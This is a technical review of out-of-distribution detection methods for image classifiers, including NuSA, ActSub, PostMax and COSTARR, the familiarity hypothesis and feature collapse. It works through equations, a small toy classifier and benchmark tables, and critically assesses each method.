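Kamoi and Kobayashi selected directions by variance, and low-variance directions need not be the ones the head ignores. Cook and colleagues worked with the null space itself. Their method, null space analysis (NuSA), computes for each fully connected layer $l$ the share of the input's length that lies in the row space of the layer's weight matrix:

$$\rho_l = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{row}}\, z_l \rVert}{\lVert z_l \rVert}$$

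For the head in the small example, this ratio is 1 for $(4,0,0)$, 0.97 for $(4,0,1)$ and 0.71 for $(4,0,4)$. At test time, NuSA flags an input if the ratio is too low, meaning that too much of the vector lies in directions the layer ignores.

Unlike a post-hoc detector, NuSA also changes the training, by adding a multiple of $\sum_l \rho_l$ to the loss. Minimising this sum lowers the ratio for the training images and pushes familiar features into the null space, which Cook and colleagues describe as their aim. But the test flags low ratios, so the training moves familiar inputs towards the range that gets flagged. This conflict makes the published results hard to interpret. The two steps would be consistent if training raised the ratio or if the test flagged high values.

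The experiment was also an easy test of NuSA, because the encoder had already learned to recognise the outlier classes. Cook and colleagues took features from a WideResNet trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a small network on the features of some classes and treated the rest as outliers. With five known classes, and averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors but did worse than a nearest-neighbour method and two others. Classification accuracy barely changed. The results therefore show that a detector can use the null space without harming the classifier, but not that the null space is the best place to look for outliers.

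### What ActSub scores in each part

*ActSub*, the detector of Zöngür and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and uses both parts of their split by singular value. The decisive part $z_{\text{dec}}$ lies along the top $k$ directions, and the ignored part $z_{\text{ign}}$ is the rest, including the null space and directions that weakly affect the logits. They choose $k$ by an equal-length rule that requires no unfamiliar images, and raising or lowering $k$ from that value made detection worse on both networks they checked.

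For the ignored part, ActSub compares directions. It searches a random tenth of the training images for those whose ignored parts have the highest cosine similarity to that of the test image, and averages these similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the average is $\bar{c}$, the score is

$$S_{\text{ign}} = -\log(1 - \bar{c})$$

The logarithm spreads out values close to 1. An average similarity of 0.90 gives a score of 2.3, and 0.99 gives 4.6.

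The score for the decisive part is an energy computed after activation shaping, a family of methods that cut or rescale individual features before calculating the logits. Such methods often depend on which features are largest, and ignored directions can interfere with that. In the small classifier, $(4,0,0)$ and $(4,0,5)$ have the same logits. A rule that kept only the largest feature would leave the first vector alone but reduce the second to $(0,0,5)$, whose logits are both zero. Projecting onto the decisive part first turns both vectors into $(4,0,0)$, so the rule treats them alike. ActSub does this and then applies SCALE, an existing shaping method. Its final score is

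$$S_{\text{ActSub}} = S_{\text{ign}}^{\gamma} \cdot S_{\text{dec}}$$

where the exponent $\gamma$ sets the influence of the ignored part.

Zöngür and colleagues choose $\gamma$ using a separate set of unfamiliar images, which could inflate their results. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they tuned a single constant on the dataset that a benchmark sets aside for tuning. This is some evidence that choosing $\gamma$ this way doesn't inflate the results either, but Lee and Kang tested a different score, and ActSub has other settings to tune, such as the strength of the shaping.

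### Far-OOD and near-OOD results

Zöngür and colleagues compared the two parts on near-OOD and far-OOD images from the OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The near-OOD images come from two datasets of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The far-OOD images come from three datasets, which include plants and animals from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures.

| Score | Part of the features | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Near-OOD FPR@95 (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD FPR@95 (%) |
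|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Decisive | 70.2 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 60.5 |
| Cosine similarity | Whole | 71.8 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 40.8 |
| Cosine similarity | Ignored | 67.5 | 76.3 | 92.7 | 29.3 |
| Shaped energy | Decisive | 84.9 | 56.4 | 93.6 | 29.3 |
| ActSub | Both | 84.2 | 52.6 | 97.0 | 14.3 |

Zöngür and colleagues conclude that ignored directions help most with far-OOD inputs and class-separating directions help most with near-OOD inputs. The first claim has strong support. With the same cosine score on far-OOD images, using only the ignored directions gives an AUROC 16.4 points higher than using only the class-separating directions. It also beats using the whole feature vector, so adding the class-separating directions makes this score worse at detecting far-OOD images.

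The second half depends more on the choice of score. With cosine similarity, the decisive part beats the ignored part by only 2.7 points on near-OOD images. Its much higher 84.9% comes from the shaped energy. SCALE on the whole feature vector reaches 81.4% on near-OOD images and 96.5% on far-OOD images, so restricting it to the decisive part gains 3.5 points on near-OOD but loses 2.9 on far-OOD. This trade-off fits the conclusion, but some of it may come from how Zöngür and colleagues tuned the shaping. They counted artistic renditions of ImageNet classes as familiar so that the score would respond to content rather than style. Removing only the null space barely changed SCALE's results, at 81.7% and 96.4%, so the near-OOD gain comes from the wider split, which also discards directions with a weak effect on the logits.

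Low-variance directions were a poor substitute for the directions the classifier ignores. When Zöngür and colleagues replaced the ignored part with the directions left over after the top 512 principal components, the cosine score's far-OOD AUROC dropped from 92.7% to 71.6%. Moving a single direction, the softmax-invariant $p$, into this low-variance part raised the AUROC to 90.6%. The null space alone, which excludes $p$, gave 92.2%. These results don't contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, because the cosine score doesn't divide by the variances and so gives small deviations little weight. They also don't rule out using the length of the low-variance part, as ViM does. But they do show that low variance alone doesn't explain why the ignored directions help in this network.

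The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the ResNet-50, the ignored part alone had a higher AUROC than the shaped energy of the decisive part on textures (98.3% vs. 89.1%), but a lower one on iNaturalist (91.8% vs. 98.7%). Both datasets count as far-OOD, so distance from the training data doesn't by itself determine which part works better. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the ignored part still reached 96.4% on textures, but only 70.4% on iNaturalist and 64.8% on photographs of places. The benefit also varies with the architecture. On a vision transformer, adding the ignored part and the split to an existing logit score raised far-OOD AUROC by only 0.3 points.

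### Do ignored directions behave like random features?

Zöngür and colleagues give two reasons why the ignored part should help detect unfamiliar inputs. First, training pulls features, including those of unfamiliar inputs, towards the class directions, so these inputs look familiar along those directions. Second, the loss has no gradient along the ignored directions, so the network keeps the behaviour there that its random starting weights gave it. Features of random networks can support difficult classification tasks, so by this argument the ignored part would be useful too.

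The premise about the gradient is correct for the null space. But training moves the features only through the encoder's weights $\theta$, which all the features share. Let $W^\top g_n$ be the gradient with respect to the features of training image $x_n$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $z(x)$ with respect to $\theta$. Small gradient steps change the features of any input $x$, familiar or not, at the rate

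$$\frac{dz(x)}{dt} = -\sum_n J(x)\,J(x_n)^\top\, W^\top g_n$$

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives a more general form of this equation. $W^\top g_n$ lies in the row space, but multiplying it by $J(x)J(x_n)^\top$ can produce a vector outside that space. The change would stay in the row space if $J(x)J(x_n)^\top$ were always a multiple of the identity matrix, but this is not guaranteed when the encoder's features share weights.

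Suppose one encoder weight $\theta$ in the small classifier feeds both the first and third features, so an image with pixel value 1 has features $(\theta, 0, \theta/2)$. If training raises $\theta$ from 1 to 4 to strengthen class 1, the features move from $(1,0,0.5)$ to $(4,0,2)$. The third feature quadruples even though the gradient along it is zero throughout.

The head also changes during training, because each step adds multiples of the training features to its rows. Its final null space therefore differs from its initial one, and a direction the finished head ignores may have had a gradient earlier. ActSub's ignored part also includes directions outside the null space, along which the gradient is small rather than zero. So the gradient argument can't establish that the ignored part keeps its initial behaviour.

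Experiments by Huang and colleagues partly support this idea. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and tracked its features for digits and for pictures of clothing. The features all started close together, but during training the digit features moved away quickly while the clothing features stayed nearer the starting point, as the equation predicts if $J(x)J(x_n)^\top$ is small for inputs unlike the training data. Unfamiliar inputs thus keep more of their initial features, but Huang and colleagues measured whole feature vectors and did not separate out the part the classifier ignores.

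Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested what happens to information that the labels don't require. They generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained networks to classify one of these properties, and then trained linear classifiers to read the other two from the upper layers. Linear classifiers could read all three properties even from an untrained network. On images of large letters made of small ones, classifiers using an untrained network's last convolutional layer identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. After a network was trained on one property, linear classifiers could still read the others at above-chance accuracy, but less accurately than before training. The survival of this irrelevant information fits the random-features account, but its decline doesn't, because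 a linear classifier can use any direction in a layer, including those that the task ignores.

There is less evidence from the null space itself. Peng and colleagues often found that features of rare classes were scattered more widely there, which suggests that training affects it. Training can also shrink unused directions, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* by Yang and colleagues describes a severe case in networks trained on images of a single style.

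*CORE*, by Yang and colleagues, removes the part of a feature vector along the predicted class's weight vector and finds that the rest points in a characteristic direction for each familiar class. Similarity to that direction, used alone, gave a higher average AUROC than energy on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (84.3% against 82.0%) but a lower one on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (75.3% against 80.3%). This pattern does not clearly count against random features. The remainder still contains the directions of the other classes, so the pattern may come from directions that the head uses. An untrained encoder might also give images of the same class similar features.

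A direct test would compare the ignored part of each image's features before and after training and try to detect unfamiliar images with an untrained encoder, but Zöngür and colleagues did neither. Even if ignored directions did behave like a random network, that would not explain why they reveal unfamiliar inputs. Random network distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar images, then flags inputs on which the trained network fails to do so. *Novelty Detection Via Blurring* (2019) tested this method with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and reports an AUROC of 94.1% on LSUN scenes but 21.1% on SVHN, which means the method usually rated house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Kamoi and Kobayashi's low-variance directions, taken from a trained ResNet, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 94%.

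## Are unfamiliar inputs recognised by the familiar features they lack?

In the small example, the input at $(1,0,0)$ gets low MSP and energy scores only because the feature that marks class 1 is weak. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on the logits mostly work this way. In their view, these detectors succeed because an unfamiliar image lacks features the network has learned, not because it contains new ones.

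A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature is positive when an image shows fur and zero otherwise. Training gives it a positive weight for the furry classes. An object from an unknown class may show some of the patterns the network has learned, but usually fewer of the ones that occur together in any one known class. Each logit then has fewer positive terms, so even the highest is low. Dietterich and Guyer apply this argument to open-set recognition, the task of rejecting objects whose class was absent from training, and to the maximum logit in particular.

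### Which features go missing

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, test images from those six classes had an average of about ten features with values above 1, while test images from the other four classes had about six.

The count alone doesn't show whether the missing features describe the object or its surroundings. Dietterich and Guyer therefore trained another classifier on eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains, using ImageNet pictures and PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object. They then blurred the object in each PASCAL picture, left the background sharp, and compared the features before and after. If $z_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of image $i$ and $\tilde z_{ij}$ is its value after blurring, the average effect over the $N_c$ images of class $c$ is

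$$O_{jc} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c}\big(z_{ij} - \tilde z_{ij}\big)$$

A feature with $O_{jc}$ above 0.02 counts as a presence feature for the class because it is stronger when the object is visible. A feature with $O_{jc}$ below −0.02 counts as an absence feature because the object suppresses it.

The test images came from seven other kinds of object, including cats and buses. Feature $j$ contributes its weight times its value to the logit, and Dietterich and Guyer compared each contribution with its average over familiar images of the predicted class. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights reduced the logit by 6.23, and absence features with negative weights reduced it by 1.11. The other presence and absence features reduced it by only 0.18. Little of the reduction came from the image strongly activating presence features that count against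 the class. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, presence features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit.

This is strong evidence about what lowers the maximum logit, but weaker evidence that the feature vector contains no sign of novelty. A feature that responds only to unfamiliar objects would stay near zero for a familiar object, blurred or not. It would count as neither a presence nor an absence feature, so these sums would omit it.

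### Predicted errors and remedies

If missing features drive the score, hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar to the detector. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring known objects, which they treated as an extreme form of occlusion. The maximum logit separated sharp images of known objects from images of unknown ones with a modest AUROC of 67.1%. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 54.0%, so the score barely separated them from unknown objects.

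If the hypothesis is right, a detector will also miss an unknown object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates its usual features and keeps the maximum logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately.

That remedy wouldn't help with a single unknown object made of familiar parts. This case was not tested directly, but the measurements suggest that it occurs. In the unfamiliar images with the highest maximum logits, presence features with positive weights contributed more than in an average familiar image. One can also produce this effect deliberately by optimising an image.

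Training a network to learn more features can reduce such errors, because an unknown object is then less likely to share every feature of a known class. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. In both cases they took the maximum over only the ten known logits, and AUROC rose from 75.7% with the first network to 88.6% with the second. The second network also had nine times as many training images, so the greater variety of classes may not explain the whole gain.

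Xu, Keuper and Kao (2024), in *Know Yourself Better*, ran a smaller test in which they could name the missing feature. They trained one network to distinguish blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by colour alone. A second network also had to recognise red circles, which forced it to use shape. The unfamiliar objects were blue rectangles, which have the colour of one known class and the shape of another. The length of the feature vector detected them with an AUROC of 81.1% in the first network and 97% in the second. MSP improved much less, from 98.2% to 99.1%, which suggests that the first network had learned something about shape even though it didn't need to.

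Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because the distance uses every feature for every class. The maximum logit did better in all five of their tests, for example by 88.3% to 59.7% on the CIFAR-10 split. But this is weak evidence about whether familiar features are missing or new ones are present, since either would move a feature vector away from its class mean. The tests also drew their new classes from the same image collections as the known ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi's distance did much better on house numbers, which look far less like CIFAR-10 images.

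### Why the feature norm often falls

When fewer features are active, the feature vector is usually shorter, so its length, the feature norm $\lVert z \rVert$, can serve as an OOD score by itself. The length also affects the logits. Without the constants $b_c$, doubling $z$ doubles every logit, so a short vector has a low maximum logit even if it points in a familiar direction.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, traced the difference in norms to the training loss. They trained a network without the constants on six CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the norms throughout training. Known and unknown classes started with similar norms, but the norms of the known classes grew much more.

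The calculation is short. Multiply a training image's features by a positive number $t$. If $y$ is its correct class, its loss becomes

$$L(t) = -t f_y + \log\sum_c e^{t f_c}$$

and its rate of change at $t=1$ is

$$L'(1) = \sum_c p_c f_c - f_y$$

This rate is the average logit, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the correct logit. If the correct logit is the highest, the difference is negative or zero, so lengthening the vector lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. If the network gives a wrong class high probability, the difference is positive and shortening the vector lowers the loss. At $(4,0,0)$ in the small example, the rate is −0.07 if class 1 is correct and 3.93 if class 2 is correct. Training therefore favours long vectors for easy images and short ones for images that the network gets badly wrong.

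This loss does not include unfamiliar images. Vaze and colleagues infer that the network treats them like difficult training images and so gives them shorter vectors. Their measurements are consistent with this, and they found that the norm alone performed remarkably well as a score.

By the same reasoning, the maximum logit should work better than MSP, because softmax removes much of the information about length. With improved training, Vaze and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 93.6% for the maximum logit and 90.1% for MSP on CIFAR-10, but only 83.0% and 82.7% on TinyImageNet, a set of 200 object classes. Better training mattered far more than the choice of score on TinyImageNet, where their simplest network reached only 69.6% with the maximum logit.

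*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a later comparison, also found that scores that depend on the norm did better, but not under all conditions. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit averaged 94.4% over six unfamiliar datasets and MSP averaged 93.4%. After training with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, MSP did better, averaging 87.8% against 86.6% for the maximum logit. With ResNet-50 networks on larger datasets, the maximum logit was better at detecting altered images of known classes (77.9% against 75.5%), but the two scores tied at 80.7% on new classes.

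### When unfamiliar inputs have larger norms

In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues found the opposite in modern networks trained on ImageNet, where unfamiliar images generally had larger norms. For one class of a large vision transformer, 20 familiar images had a mean norm of 3.48. Images from five unfamiliar datasets that the network assigned to the same class had mean norms between 5.26 and 5.92. These images strongly activated features that were weak in the familiar ones. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found smaller norms for unfamiliar images on small datasets, and suggest the outcome may depend on the training data and the loss.

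Their detector, PostMax, divides the highest logit by the norm:

$$r(x) = \frac{\max_c f_c}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

It then converts $r$ into a probability by fitting a distribution to the ratios of correctly classified training images. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so the ratio alone determines how well the method separates inputs. Without the constants $b_c$, the ratio depends only on the direction of $z$. Dividing helps if unfamiliar images have high logits because their vectors are long, but if their vectors are short, it removes the signal that Vaze and colleagues recommend using.

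*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, accepts this objection. It concludes, from earlier published results rather than new measurements across networks, that unfamiliar inputs don't have consistently larger or smaller norms than familiar ones. A single rule about norms is therefore unreliable. In one network, some known classes had smaller norms than the unknown images and others had larger ones.

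The two findings are compatible because losing familiar features shortens the vector, while activating unexpected ones lengthens it. In the small example, the mean of class 1 has norm 4, the input at $(1,0,0)$ has norm 1, and the input at $(4,0,4)$ has norm 5.7. An unfamiliar input with both changes could have the usual norm.

### The attenuation hypothesis

Rabinowitz and colleagues use the weights of the head to explain the unexpected activations. To score one class, the head must ignore many features that matter to other classes, so training gives those features small weights for that class. This attenuation helps to classify familiar images but also discards evidence that an image belongs to no known class. According to their attenuation hypothesis, a robust detector needs the features both before and after the weights are applied.

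For class $c$, the weighted features form the vector

$$h_c = z \odot w_c$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, an operation called the Hadamard product. The logit is the sum of the entries of $h_c$ plus the constant $b_c$. A feature with a weight near zero therefore has almost no effect on that logit, however strong it is.

Attenuated features need not lie in the null space of the head. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that in several ImageNet networks, each feature has a large weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for others. The head as a whole uses these features, but the logit of the predicted class may not reflect them.

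COSTARR joins $z$ and $h_c$ into one vector $q_c = [z, h_c]$, with twice as many entries as $z$. For each class, it stores the mean $\bar q_c$ over correctly classified training images. At test time it takes the predicted class $m$ and computes the similarity

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{q_m \cdot \bar q_m}{\lVert q_m\rVert\,\lVert \bar q_m\rVert}\right)$$

which is the cosine similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The final score multiplies this by a normalised logit:

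$$S_{\text{COSTARR}} = \lambda(x)\, s(x), \qquad \lambda(x) = \frac{f_m - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

Here $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest logits on correctly classified training images, and COSTARR limits $\lambda$ to $[0, 1]$.

The small classifier shows how the parts differ. The table uses the mean of class 1, $(4,0,0)$, as the reference.

| Feature vector | Norm | Maximum logit | PostMax ratio $r$ | COSTARR similarity $s$ |
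|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,0,0)$ | 4.0 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $(4,0,4)$ | 5.7 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| $(4,0,1)$ | 4.1 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The maximum logit falls for $(1,0,0)$, which has too little of the familiar feature, but not for $(4,0,4)$, which has an unexpected one. The PostMax ratio and the COSTARR similarity fall for $(4,0,4)$ but not for $(1,0,0)$. The full COSTARR score multiplies the similarity by a logit, so it falls for both. But cosine similarity ignores the variance of each feature, so COSTARR barely falls for $(4,0,1)$, which the Mahalanobis distance flags.

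Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with ImageNet class 389 in Hiera-H, a vision transformer. They compared 40 images of the class with images from NINCO, a dataset built to contain no ImageNet classes, choosing those that the network most confidently assigned to class 389. The mean logit was 8.959 for the known images and 9% lower, at 8.143, for the unknown ones. Many features of the unknown images looked quite different from those of the known images, but small weights had suppressed them. The mean COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known images and 43% lower, at 0.369, for the unknown ones.

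If $f_{\min}$ were zero, the normalised logit would also differ by only 9%, so most of the gap would have to come from the similarity. A higher $f_{\min}$ would increase the logit's share. The example also compares means for a single class, using unknown images selected from those the logit handles badly, so it doesn't show how often the scores overlap.

### How well COSTARR works

The full benchmark covers five networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC (%) for separating ImageNet images from NINCO images.

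| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 81.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.9 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 83.1 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| ViT-H | 82.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Hiera-H | 83.5 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 90.7 |

COSTARR performs best on all five networks. The maximum logit does worse than MSP on every one, so the overall level of the logits, which helped on CIFAR-10, is misleading here. PostMax improves on the maximum logit on four, as we would expect if unfamiliar images have long feature vectors.

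Rabinowitz and colleagues also measured accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance on other data. A detector scores well on this measure by rejecting unknown images and accepting known ones with the right label. COSTARR scored highest in all 20 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset, beating PostMax by 0.1 to 7 percentage points. But COMBOOD, which combines nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, has a higher reported AUROC for textures on a ResNet-50, at 97.0% compared with COSTARR's 90.5%.

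These results show that COSTARR works well, but not that the suppressed features are the reason. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether they are by removing parts of the score. The next table gives their results on NINCO, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the accuracy above, this measure requires both correct labels and successful rejection.

| Version | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
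| Weighted features $h_c$ only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Features $z$ only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |
| PostMax | 0.624 | 0.773 | 0.784 |

On the ResNet-50, the unweighted features perform far better than the weighted ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the reduced versions also choose the class by similarity, while full COSTARR uses the classifier's own prediction. The low value of 0.365 may therefore be partly due to choosing the wrong class rather than to poor detection.

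On Hiera-H, the weighted features alone reach 0.807, and adding the unweighted ones raises this by only 0.002. Both versions clearly beat PostMax, so much of the benefit there seems to come from comparing a whole pattern of features with the class mean. A logit sums the entries of $h_c$ and loses that pattern, so a large entry in one place can make up for a missing entry elsewhere. The similarity to the mean falls when unexpected features appear, but also when some expected features are missing while others remain, so a drop doesn't show which change has occurred.

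### Measuring novel features directly

A network trained on familiar images is unlikely to develop features for things it has never seen. Dietterich and Guyer therefore think that relying on familiarity seems to be inherent to learning features from data. They compare this to kittens that were raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines and became almost blind to lines in the other direction. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to get round this limit by measuring how much of the image the network leaves unexplained.

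They use a B-cos network, whose calculation for any one image $x$ reduces to a single linear map. Training encourages the weights of this map, $v(x)$, to align with the parts of the image that drive the output. The novelty score is

$$N(x) = 1 - \cos\big(v(x), x\big)$$

and is high if the weights match little of the image. Sivaprasad and Fritz add a multiple of it to a familiarity-based score, the distance from the image's features to the two nearest training vectors. Both scores are higher for more unusual images. To detect small defects they apply the formula to the pixels, and to detect new kinds of object they apply it to features from later layers.

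In Sivaprasad and Fritz's hardest test of object recognition, one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the most easily confused CIFAR-100 class is the anomaly. Adding the novelty score raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves, and from 0.87 to 0.96 for birds against kangaroos. It made no difference for cats against rabbits or trucks against pickup trucks. Across three benchmarks, they report about 40% fewer missed anomalies, but they chose the best threshold for each class using the test labels, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

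The familiarity hypothesis better explains why logit-based detectors reject a familiar object when it is hidden, because its logit can fall without any new features appearing. It also explains why training on more classes helps even when the extra logits are unused. Novel or unexpected features better explain the larger norms that Cruz and colleagues found, and images such as those assigned to class 389, where the logit stays high while the feature pattern changes. They may also explain why directions the head ignores detect far-OOD images so well, although losing familiar content along those directions would have a similar effect.

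The distinction between new features and missing familiar ones depends partly on how finely a detector examines the image. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with defects such as scratches, the combined score of Sivaprasad and Fritz reached an AUROC of 89.3%. PatchCore, which compares small regions of an image with regions of normal images, reached 99.1% using familiarity alone. A scratch adds something new to an otherwise normal-looking photograph, but the small region containing it lacks the familiar surface.

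## Does training erase the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input?

A detector can respond to a scratch or an odd texture only if the encoder's features retain some trace of it. Training on class labels doesn't guarantee this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random errors, so the best classifier uses only $x_1$. A classifier that has discarded $x_2$ treats the input $(1, 1000)$ the same as $(1, 0)$, even though an $x_2$ of 1000 is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

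Whether this is a mistake depends on what $x_2$ measures. The classifier should flag an extreme value if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but should ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether ignoring $x_2$ is a mistake.

An encoder that maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones suffers from what van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. To prevent it, they train a network that classifies inputs by their similarity $K_c$ to the centre of each class $c$, and they add a penalty on the gradient of the summed similarities:

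$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c \big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2$$

The penalty grows if the output changes too quickly or too slowly with the input. In a two-dimensional test, a version that penalized only fast changes gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates. But even the full penalty can't rule out collapse, because it constrains only the length of the gradient. In the example with two numbers, an output that changes at a rate of 1 with $x_1$ and not at all with $x_2$ incurs no penalty.

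With no pressure to keep or remove $x_2$, its weight could stay near its random starting value, as the random-features explanation of ignored directions assumes. Weight decay pushes it toward zero. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues analyze this effect for a linear encoder $z = Ax$ and two classes. The input is $x = ya + s$, where $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that carries the label, and $s$ is unrelated variation. The best $A$ responds only to $a$, because weight on any other direction increases the penalty without improving the predictions. Moving the input at right angles to $a$ then leaves the features unchanged. Deep networks discard irrelevant information less completely, since Hermann and Lampinen could still read irrelevant properties from them after training.

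### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described a more extreme compression called neural collapse. It develops in the penultimate layer when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. Liu and Qin (2023) write its four properties as limits in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*.

| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Features of each class gather at their mean | $\Sigma_{\text{within}} \to 0$ |
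| Class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart | $\cos(\mu_c - \mu,\ \mu_{c'} - \mu) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ |
| Weight vectors line up with the class means | $\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert} - \frac{\mu_c-\mu}{\lVert \mu_c-\mu\rVert} \to 0$ |
| The head chooses the class with the nearest mean | $\arg\max_c f_c \to \arg\min_c \lVert z-\mu_c\rVert$ |

The lowest cosine that all pairs of $C$ vectors can share is $-1/(C-1)$. With three classes the means form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. The small classifier from the earlier examples already has the right angle for two classes, because its centred means, $(2,-2,0)$ and $(-2,2,0)$, have a cosine of −1. Under full collapse, the standard deviation of its third feature would also fall from 0.1 to 0.

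Fully collapsed training features lie on $C$ points, which span $C-1$ dimensions around their overall mean. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, that is 9 of the 512 dimensions, and the training features don't vary in the other 503. But the four properties describe only the training images. An unfamiliar image might move into those 503 dimensions, where even a tiny displacement would reveal it, or it might land on a class mean, where no detector using these features could detect it.

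### Networks trained on one kind of image

Yang and colleagues argue that when all the training classes share one visual style, the network tends to represent unfamiliar images much like familiar ones. If every training image is a microscope slide, the features that distinguish slides from photographs are the same for every class, so they don't help to predict the label. The training loss doesn't reward keeping these features, and weight decay tends to shrink them. Many training methods also crop images and change their colours at random, which makes the network less sensitive to style. Yang and colleagues call the result domain-sensitivity collapse. They expect it to be milder for varied collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where differences in style partly coincide with differences between classes.

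They measured the collapse in the eight ResNet-50 networks mentioned earlier, having held back about a third of the classes from each dataset to serve as unfamiliar inputs. Their main measure is the effective rank of the features,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \hat\lambda_j \log \hat\lambda_j\Big)$$

where $\hat\lambda_j$ is the share of the total variance along principal component $j$. If $k$ components share the variance equally and the rest have none, the effective rank is $k$.

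| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Rank per class | Variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.9% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 2.8% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| Tissue (kidney cells) | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 7.2% |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 65.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 6.5% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 13.2 | 77.2% |
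| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 61.6 | 89.5% |

In the first six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, out of a possible 2,048, and Yang and colleagues call these datasets severely collapsed. The garbage and rocks datasets vary so much within each class that networks trained on them kept many more directions. The yoga features vary in few directions, but most of that variation lies within classes, so the surviving directions are not simply the ones that separate the classes.

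### What the distance theorem shows

Yang and colleagues also give a theorem about why detectors should fail on collapsed features. Let $P$ project onto the top principal components, roughly $C-1$ of them, and let $z_\perp = (I-P)z$ be the rest of the feature vector. The theorem compares the nearest-neighbour distances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average amount by which one would have to shift the scores of one group to match those of the other:

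$$W_1\big(S_{\text{kNN}}(z_{\text{ID}}),\, S_{\text{kNN}}(z_{\text{OOD}})\big) \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two groups within the top directions, and $\tau^2$ is an upper limit on the average of $\lVert z_\perp\rVert^2$. The constant $L_k$, which is at most 1, limits how quickly the score changes with the features. So if the two groups look alike in the directions where training features vary most, and neither extends far in the other directions, their scores are nearly the same.

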